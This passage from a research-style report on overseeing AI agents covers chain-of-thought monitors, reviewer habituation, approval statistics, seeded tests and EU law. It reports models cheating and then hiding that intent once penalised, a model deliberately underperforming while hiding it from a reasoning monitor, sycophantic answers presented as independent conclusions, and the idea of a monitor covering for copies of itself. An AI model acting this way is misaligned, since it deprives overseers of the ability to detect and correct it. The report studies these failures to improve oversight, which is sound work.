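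OpenAI then trained a model with a penalty whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated somewhat less, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, also recommended monitoring the chain of thought and warned that its usefulness for monitoring may be fragile.

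OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, tried to measure that usefulness with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
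- In a process test, a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In an outcome test, the researchers can check a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², combines the monitor's success on both kinds of case. In its basic form it is

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

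The shop's monitor would score 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.89, although only 8% of its alerts are real. The score is useful for comparing models and monitors, but it doesn't measure how many false alerts a company will face.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and two large training runs did not materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI also found that when it asked a model a follow-up question about what it had done, it could learn more from the reasoning behind the reply than from the reply. There were exceptions, including one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI cautions that its artificial tests may not predict how well monitors detect misbehaviour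 in real use. It later published datasets and code from the project so that other developers could report the same measurements.

The chain of thought would help only a little with the double refund. The first worker wasn't trying to deceive anybody, and if it overlooked the remark about the bank, its reasoning may not mention the bank. But the second worker's reasoning might include the assumption that nobody had repaid the customer, which a monitor with access to the letter could check.

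### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using three monitors: one read only the reasoning, one only the actions, and one both. Astra scored lower than Sol across most lengths of output when the monitor read only the reasoning or read both, and higher when it read only the actions.

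Much of the gap arises because Astra's reasoning is often short and sometimes empty, so it leaves out evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, though it persisted in two environments. In one of these, a user's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning presented them as independent conclusions. The better score for actions is only partly good news, since in one test it rose because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding the leak of confidential figures, not because it was less inclined to hide it.

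Astra may write less because it needs fewer written steps to solve a problem, and a monitor can't read steps that aren't written down. According to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra and Sol maths problems to answer without any written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could handle problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol.

Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular form, such as only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out something incriminating.

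Further tests support this concern. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. Letting the monitor read the actions as well didn't solve the problem, because a deliberate error looks like an ordinary mistake. Destructive actions were easier to recognise. When OpenAI had Astra attack a decoy system, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide its reasoning about hard maths problems from a monitor, which suggests that misconduct requiring long reasoning would still leave visible signs.

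OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that most of these findings come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. These are fair reasons to think Astra is safer in ordinary use, but they rely on the model behaving well, and monitors are meant to detect when it doesn't. OpenAI writes in the system card that another decline of this size would soon make it much less confident in its current monitors.

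The cause of the change in controllability is still uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. In this design, a model passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. The experts mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further until no one could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design does not explain the change, and thinks it unlikely that training directly penalised certain kinds of reasoning.

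### When the monitor resembles the agent

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same things. If the agent doesn't recognize that a payment is improper, the monitor might not either. A model with goals of its own might even decide not to report another instance of itself.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a simpler form of the problem in ten models, none of which showed signs of scheming. They asked each model to rate an action either later in the conversation where it took place or in a new conversation. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct in the original conversation. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code.

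The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced. In tests of code, a model normally rated the correct solution higher in 99% of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. This fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The shop can therefore avoid much of the bias by running its monitor in a separate conversation. Khullar and colleagues add that tests on prepared examples can miss the bias, because the monitor hasn't produced the actions it judges.

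A separate conversation doesn't help if the model lacks relevant knowledge or has learned to tolerate a certain shortcut. OpenAI answers this objection by checking every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. It still relies mainly on its most powerful models, partly because the misbehaviour it sees most often is an excessive drive to complete the task rather than an attempt to protect other copies. Its December 2025 evaluations give this choice some support, since more capable models were generally better monitors.

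As with agents, using several monitors helps less the more their mistakes overlap. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent and 10% if they were identical. An older model from the same company may share much of its training data and methods with the newer one, so the true figure is probably in between, but OpenAI has not published it. A second monitor also adds false alarms. If either of the shop's two monitors can raise an alert and each wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless actions, reviewers get about 200 false alerts a day instead of 100.

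Monitors can also fail because of their own safety training. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the monitor, and its provider's safeguards rejected 15 of the 347 requests to examine an action, apparently because the records contained harmful material. Fourteen of the 15 came from harmful runs. They sensibly counted each refusal as an alert, but without those alerts the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6% instead of 72.8%. A company that treated a refusal as "nothing found" would have no working monitor in some of the cases where it most needed one.

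## Which signals should be collected from the people who oversee the agents?

People receive the monitor's alerts and the refund shop's 1,000 daily approval prompts. The shop already stores their answers to the prompts, but as the double payment showed, an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the case. The shop also needs to record how reviewers reach their decisions and occasionally test whether those decisions are right.

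### What each signal measures

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each one stays open, and how often reviewers escalate or override. The table covers these and other signals a company could collect from its review software. All of them can change for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review.

| Signal | What it can show | What else changes it |
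|---|---|---|
| Approval and rejection rates, by type of request | How readily a reviewer objects | Better or worse work by the agents; a different mix of requests |
| Time to decision | The most time the reviewer can have spent reading | Time in the queue; other tasks; practice |
| Details opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the evidence | Opening a document without reading it |
| Comments | What the reviewer noticed | Good work needs few comments |
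| Interruptions | Whether a person watching a live feed steps in | Well-behaved agents; a supervisor without the authority to stop them |
| Standing permissions | Which actions no longer reach a person | Sensible delegation of safe actions |
| Reversals found later | Which decisions turned out to be wrong | Errors that nobody notices; complaints that arrive weeks later |

Time to decision is easy to mistake for reading time. In the refund trace, six seconds passed between the approval prompt and the answer. If the reviewer spent four of those finishing another case, only two were left for reading. The software should therefore record when the request arrived, when it appeared on the reviewer's screen, and when the reviewer answered.

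*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the code waited longer and got less attention once someone opened it. However, their data don't separate waiting from reading, so the longer delay could also reflect greater care, and reviewers may have written fewer comments because they found less to correct.

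A log of opened documents gives firmer evidence, but it can only show neglect. A reviewer who approved the double payment without opening the customer's letter can't have known about the bank's refund. Opening the letter doesn't prove that the reviewer understood it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without producing an error. The study recorded their actions, gaze and physiological signals, and asked for their own assessments. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect, so a log of their clicks could have looked like diligent review.

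Reid and colleagues suggest testing understanding directly by giving reviewers a finished case and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The company then scores the accuracy of the account, the time it took and any handoffs the reviewer missed. It also asks how confident the reviewer is, which would reveal the kind of overconfidence described in *Looks Fine to Me*. For the double payment, a good answer would trace the error to the first worker's summary. The test takes far longer than an ordinary approval, so it suits an occasional sample.

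Reversals reveal some mistakes more readily than others. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will probably complain, but a customer who is refunded twice may not. The shop would therefore learn about many of its false alarms but few of its misses, unless it also rechecked a random sample of approvals.

### Why request types and settings matter

The best public figures on approval behaviour come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

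An approval rate that combines plans and single requests can change even if nobody's behaviour does. Suppose a reviewer approves plans less often than single requests, and both rates stay constant. If the mix shifts from 100 plans and 900 single requests to 10 plans and 990 single requests, the combined approval rate rises from 93.4% to 96.6%. A manager who saw only the combined rate might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

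Many users may approve single requests by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but the rate isn't enough to show this. Most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company acknowledges, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm, such as changing their mind about what they want. Anthropic was announcing an automated check to replace most of these approval prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of manual approval.

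Some users may also check the plan closely and then approve the individual steps without much thought. This is reasonable only if the agent keeps to the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A company can check whether that trust is justified by comparing the approved plan with the actions in the trace.

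Settings matter even more, because they determine which requests a person sees. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. If these are shares of all users, as the total suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

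When an agent acts under a standing permission, the reviewer gets no prompt, so the approval rate doesn't count the action. Suppose a refund reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 requests a day, or 97%, and then creates a standing permission for small refunds. This removes 600 daily requests, all of which the reviewer used to approve. The reviewer now approves 370 of the remaining 400, or 92.5%, and looks stricter, although 600 refunds a day are paid without review.

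The shop should record who created each standing permission, when, what it allows, and how many actions have used it. It can then report the share of payments that a person saw, here 40%, next to the approval rate. A low share isn't necessarily bad. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules so that people can concentrate on the rest. But the company should choose deliberately which actions to automate, rather than leave that to reviewers as they grant individual permissions.

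### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

Even for a single type of request with no standing permissions, reviewers with the same approval rate can differ greatly in skill. For example, two reviewers could judge the same 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and approve the same number even though one is much better at spotting the harmful ones.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
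| Harmless requests rejected | 21 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| d′ | 3.3 | 0.6 |

The sensitivity index d′ shows the difference between the two reviewers. It is the normal score of the detection rate minus that of the false-alarm rate. The first reviewer's detection rate of 90% has a normal score of 1.28 and their false-alarm rate of 2.1% has a score of −2.03, so their d′ is 1.28 + 2.03, or about 3.3. The second reviewer's is −1.28 + 1.89, or about 0.6. A person who rejected requests at random would have a d′ of 0, so the second reviewer does little better than chance.

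A companion measure, the criterion, shows how much evidence of a problem a person needs before rejecting something. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, describes it as the place where the overseer draws the line between flawed and sound work. The usual formula is

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means the person is more reluctant to reject. The shop's reviewers went from eight catches and 99 false alarms to five catches and 17 false alarms. Their d′, which measures how well they tell bad refunds from good ones, stayed at about 2.1 while c rose from 0.2 to 1.1, so training them to recognise bad refunds would probably help less than asking them to object sooner.

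The formula for d′ fails when a reviewer catches everything or nothing, because the normal score is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction:

corrected detection rate = (catches + 0.5) / (harmful items + 1)

If the first reviewer had caught all ten harmful requests, the corrected rate would be 10.5/11, or 95.5%, and d′ would be about 3.7. Catching all of 100 harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate would give a d′ of about 4.6. The shop should therefore compare only reviewers who have judged similar numbers of harmful items.

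### Seeded tests and their origin in airports

The shop can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily by rechecking the 30 requests a reviewer rejected. It can't recheck all 970 approvals every time to find the misses, but it can use seeded tests to estimate how often they occur.

In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* described a new US Federal Aviation Administration system called threat image projection, which inserted pictures of guns and other weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and recorded whether screeners noticed them. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 remark by the psychologist Broadbent on similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspection.

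Airports now generally add images of fictional threats to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how well airport screeners' scores on planted images measure skill. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, then compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted images can therefore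 distinguish better screeners from worse ones.

Doing so takes many planted items per person. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have

new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Buser and colleagues found that this formula matched their data well. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers consider 0.7 enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. If the shop planted 20 items a day among ten reviewers, each reviewer would see two a day and take about three months to reach 125 and nearly a year to reach 481. The shop could report on the whole team much sooner.

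A good seeded test for the refund system would imitate the double payment, so that a reviewer could catch the mistake only by opening the customer's letter. A prompt with an absurd amount would be much easier to catch.

The software must also block the payment if the reviewer approves it. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic handled this by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command.

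### When reviewers recognise the tests

A test overstates a reviewer's skill if the planted items look different from real ones. People have had this concern about the airport system since it began. *Test and Evaluation Plan* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' responses to fictional and real threats in a laboratory. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) still warns that some images look artificial, which could undermine the system. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners at one international airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

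The European screeners also caught a smaller share of real items in the covert tests (79%) than of planted images. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. Scores on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. As the average score passed 90%, it also became harder to distinguish between screeners by their scores. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when that happens.

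Reviewers in the shop might spot a planted refund because its order number is out of sequence or the customer has no purchase history. Replaying a past near miss, as Reid and colleagues suggest, avoids some of these clues. The shop first needs to give someone enough time to study the old case and establish the right answer, and can then check whether reviewers reach the same answer at their normal workload. It also needs to change names and dates so that nobody recognises the case and customers' details aren't shared unnecessarily.

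Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′ for airport screeners, because the screeners also rejected many bags for reasons such as oversized liquids, and the system stored only the total number of rejections. A refund reviewer may similarly reject a legitimate claim because the amount contains a typo. If the software prompts reviewers for a reason with each rejection, the shop can separate justified corrections from false alarms.

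### How seeding changes what reviewers expect

Planted items also change the behaviour they measure. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Misses in the experiment rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

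*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in the criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on d′. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

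At the shop, 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. Adding 20 planted harmful requests raises it to 30 in 1,020, or 2.9%, the same rate as at the European airport. Reviewers who expect harmful requests more often may object more readily, so their detection rate may be higher during the test than before it. If the shop stops testing after one month, the result may not hold for the next.

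The same effect can be a reason to keep planting items permanently. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, improved detection in the ordinary trials without a measurable rise in false alarms. But an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as catches, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The shop should therefore track both catches and false alarms.

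The benefit may not extend to kinds of harm that the tests leave out. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the one that appeared more often in the added trials. Tests that contain only double refunds might help reviewers catch double refunds but not replies that expose a customer's address. Rare kinds of harm are also the easiest to miss. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop should plant several kinds of harmful request and report the detection rate for each.

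Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "no target" was larger when people learned the right answer after every item, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. The shop could give feedback only on planted items, as Becker and colleagues did. Buser and colleagues mention another problem that airports have met. A screener who learns that a suspicious object isn't a planted image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A refund reviewer who objects to a request and sees "this is not a test" could make the same mistake.

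Planted items take up time that reviewers might better spend on real cases. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Nearly all the evidence on the prevalence effect comes from people looking for objects or letters in pictures. Reviewing a refund means comparing documents, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong for that kind of work.

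### Privacy, consent and the law

Recording how carefully people review involves monitoring employees in detail. Under European data protection law, consent is generally a weak basis for collecting this data, because employees may not feel free to refuse. A company usually has to rely on another legal ground, such as its legitimate interest in preventing harm, and show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Logging whether a reviewer opened the customer's letter is easier to justify than filming the reviewer's eyes.

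Seeded tests require secrecy only about which items are tests. The European screeners knew that the system was measuring them. A refund shop can likewise tell reviewers that it runs tests, roughly how often, who sees the results and how long it keeps them. Reviewers who haven't been told this and discover a planted case may reasonably feel that their employer has tricked them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require anyone to measure automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules rarely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

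Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, if those workers will be subject to it. People who only supervise a high-risk system may not count as subject to it. That changes if the employer uses AI to judge the supervisors, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A language model that grades reviewers' comments could therefore qualify, while a spreadsheet that calculates d′ would not. Both articles fall under the postponed high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act already bans using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, except for medical and safety purposes.

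Tying pay or discipline to these measurements can also make them less reliable. If a manager rewards long reading times, reviewers can leave prompts open while they do something else. If the manager rewards opening documents, reviewers can open every letter without reading it. Catches on seeded tests are harder to fake, but a reviewer can still raise that score by rejecting nearly everything, so the manager would have to consider false alarms too. The shop will get more reliable data if it uses the click and timing records to improve the review process and bases decisions about individuals on enough seeded tests to support them.

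## How does human oversight change with experience and workload?

As reviewers gain experience, they tend to approve more of what agents do. A usage study by Anthropic and a study of code reviewers on GitHub both found this over several months, and an experiment with paid testers found a similar change within a single session. The reason is less clear, though it would affect how a company responds. Reviewers may have learned that the agents are reliable, they may have too much to read, or repetition may have dulled their attention.

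### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

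More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic concludes that beginners rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, as more freedom for the agent with only slightly more intervention. The rates of auto-approval and interruption both roughly doubled, but auto-approval rose by about 20 percentage points and interruption by about 4.

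The auto-approval rate is also a share of sessions, while the interruption rate is a share of turns. Suppose an experienced user runs 100 sessions of 10 turns each. At the reported rates, 40 sessions (400 turns) run without approval prompts, and the user interrupts 90 of the 1,000 turns. If the interruptions are spread evenly, 36 of them fall in the auto-approved sessions. But all 90 could fall in the other 60 sessions, which would mean the user never interrupted an auto-approved session. Anthropic's curves average over all users at each level of experience, so they fit both cases, but its interpretation requires something closer to an even spread.

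Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 14% from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An agent that pays the same customer twice is harder to notice than a stuck one because it looks as if it is working normally.

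Part of the rise in auto-approval with experience could be a difference between enthusiasts and casual users that existed from the start. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The beginners included everyone who had just signed up.

Anthropic also suggests that new users approve each action partly because that is the default, and that some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting they prefer. Experienced users may interrupt more, it adds, because they attempt harder tasks. The company warns that software is unusually easy to supervise from a distance because people can test code before releasing it. The refund shop cannot test a payment this way.

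### More approvals and fewer comments on GitHub

Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 GitHub reviews of AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes, or comment without giving a verdict. The reviews span about seven months in 2025 and come from 400 people who had each written at least ten reviews.

Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments without a verdict made up more than half of the reviews in every tenth.

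The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the first and last tenths of reviews. When Yu and colleagues instead split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period, approvals rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The smaller figure is safer to use because the paper doesn't fully explain how they divided the reviews into tenths. If they sorted reviews by absolute number (a person's 5th, 50th or 150th review), the last tenth would consist mostly of work by the 52 people with 50 or more reviews, since the typical reviewer wrote only 17. In the later period, 52% of reviewers approved more than before, 28% approved less and the rest did not change.

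For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects.

| Month (2025) | Agents' code approved | People's code approved |
|---|---|---|
| January | 30.7% | 37.8% |
| June | About 39% | 29.1% |
| July | 41.7% | 22.2% (207 reviews) |

Approval of people's code fell by almost 9 points between January and June, about as much as approval of agents' code rose, so reviewers in these projects were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues don't explain the fall. Different people may have been submitting code by then, in which case the comparison group was changing too. The monthly figures also don't follow the same reviewers over time, and only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both halves of the period to do so.

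The study's biggest gap is that it did not measure code quality. The four main agents in the data were all updated during 2025, so their code may have improved. If the share of sound pull requests had risen from 30.1% to 36.8%, a reviewer who judged every pull request correctly would have produced exactly the observed increase. Yu and colleagues point out that the typical pull request did not get smaller, but its size doesn't show whether the code is sound.

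Yu and colleagues place more weight on the 22% fall in comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable approval rates wrote as many as before. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that people inspected the code less. But the fall may be partly a result of the extra approvals, because reviewers usually comment when they withhold a verdict and often have nothing to add when they approve. Reviewers who approve more will therefore tend to write less even if they read just as carefully. Counting comments only on approved changes would be a better test of whether inspection declined.

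### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that they should have rejected. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, did so. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check caught far more of the same commands.

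Better agents cannot explain these misses, because testers should have rejected every planted command. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people rather than tracking the same person as they tire. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If the position depended on the time or on progress through the task, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

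A change in the mix of testers could produce the reported drop from 17% to 5% even if nobody's attention declined. Suppose careful testers always catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty testers always catch 5%. If the early group is 60% careful and 40% hasty, it catches 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%, or 17%. If the late group is entirely hasty, it catches 5%.

Anthropic doesn't give the sizes of the two groups. If the late group had 100 people, five catches would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell a loss of skill from a greater reluctance to object.

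The setting probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have raised it, but they did not know that the test concerned their approvals. As with its approval figures, Anthropic had a commercial interest in manual review performing poorly.

Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in the session, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Habituation can set in after two or three exposures, so some testers may have stopped reading almost immediately. Others may already have had the habit from years of clicking through prompts in other software, or may not have understood what the command would do.

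### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Each of the three explanations makes a prediction that these data can test, at least roughly.

| Explanation | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Approval rises for agents that have improved, and reviewers still catch real problems | On GitHub, approval rose only for agents' code; the paid testers missed most planted commands |
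| Workload | Approval rises for everything in a crowded queue | Waiting times on GitHub more than tripled, but approval of people's code fell |
| Habituation | Scrutiny falls with the number of similar items, whatever their quality | Comments fell with experience, and testers caught less after 50 prompts; both have other possible causes |

Some of the additional trust in agents is probably justified. In a conversation on software developer Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team recalls that with an early model she read every permission prompt very carefully and often said no. She delegated more as the models improved. She is not a neutral source, but her account shows how someone who began by reading every prompt can come to approve more. Anthropic's internal figures fit her account. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per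 session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People's work also changes as they gain experience. Anthropic found that over seven months the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people used the agent more to run code, analyse data and write documents. If someone approves more by the seventh month, the reason may simply be that their tasks have changed.

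Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which means the rejection rate had more than halved. This trend is hard to interpret. The models improved over those five months, but users also changed their settings and some moved to the automated check, so the August prompts came from a different mix of people and tasks.

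Trust based on ordinary work can also be too high. People learn only from the mistakes they notice, so agents appear more reliable to those who check less carefully. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful and a refund reviewer has approved 500 requests without hearing of a problem. If the reviewer could recognise every harmful request, a clean record that long would occur by chance only about 8% of the time, so it would be strong evidence that harmful requests were rarer than one in 200. But a reviewer who catches one harmful request in ten would have a record that looks clean about 78% of the time.

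The evidence that workload affects oversight is strongest at companies that use many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Inc. Russia, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. These figures come from a company that sells the agents and uses them unusually heavily. They show that people can't read everything, but they don't measure how carefully people check what they do read.

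People also seem less involved when a task has many steps. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used for the estimates sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people can end up overseeing less of the work on tasks where mistakes are hardest to find.

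On GitHub, the evidence that workload leads reviewers to approve more is weak. Yu and colleagues found that longer waits for review were only slightly correlated with approval (0.08), which could easily be chance. Pressure from long queues should also have made reviewers more lenient towards code written by people, but it didn't. Busy reviewers may still have saved their time for their colleagues' code and approved the agents' code with little scrutiny, which would produce the same pattern.

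Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because approval seemed to depend on how many pull requests from agents a person had reviewed, not on the date. In separate calculations for each reviewer, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. But the two effects are hard to separate, because a reviewer's experience grows over time and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews. The result is also compatible with justified trust, because people learn what an agent can do by reviewing its work.

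"Habituation" also covers changes over different periods. The vigilance decrement that Mackworth studied happens within a single watch. The paid testers' results are on the same timescale, and a shorter shift or a break might help. On GitHub, people reviewed a few pull requests at a time over several months, so tiredness within a session is unlikely to explain much. Even a well-rested reviewer could have learned over half a year that checking rarely changes the result.

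All three explanations are probably partly true. Some direct evidence suggests that people catch less just after answering many prompts, although the experiment with paid testers may exaggerate this effect. Improved agents and less careful reviewing explain the rise in approvals over months about equally well.

### When the reviewer adopts the agent's view

An agent can also influence a careful reviewer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts who work out cause and effect from data.

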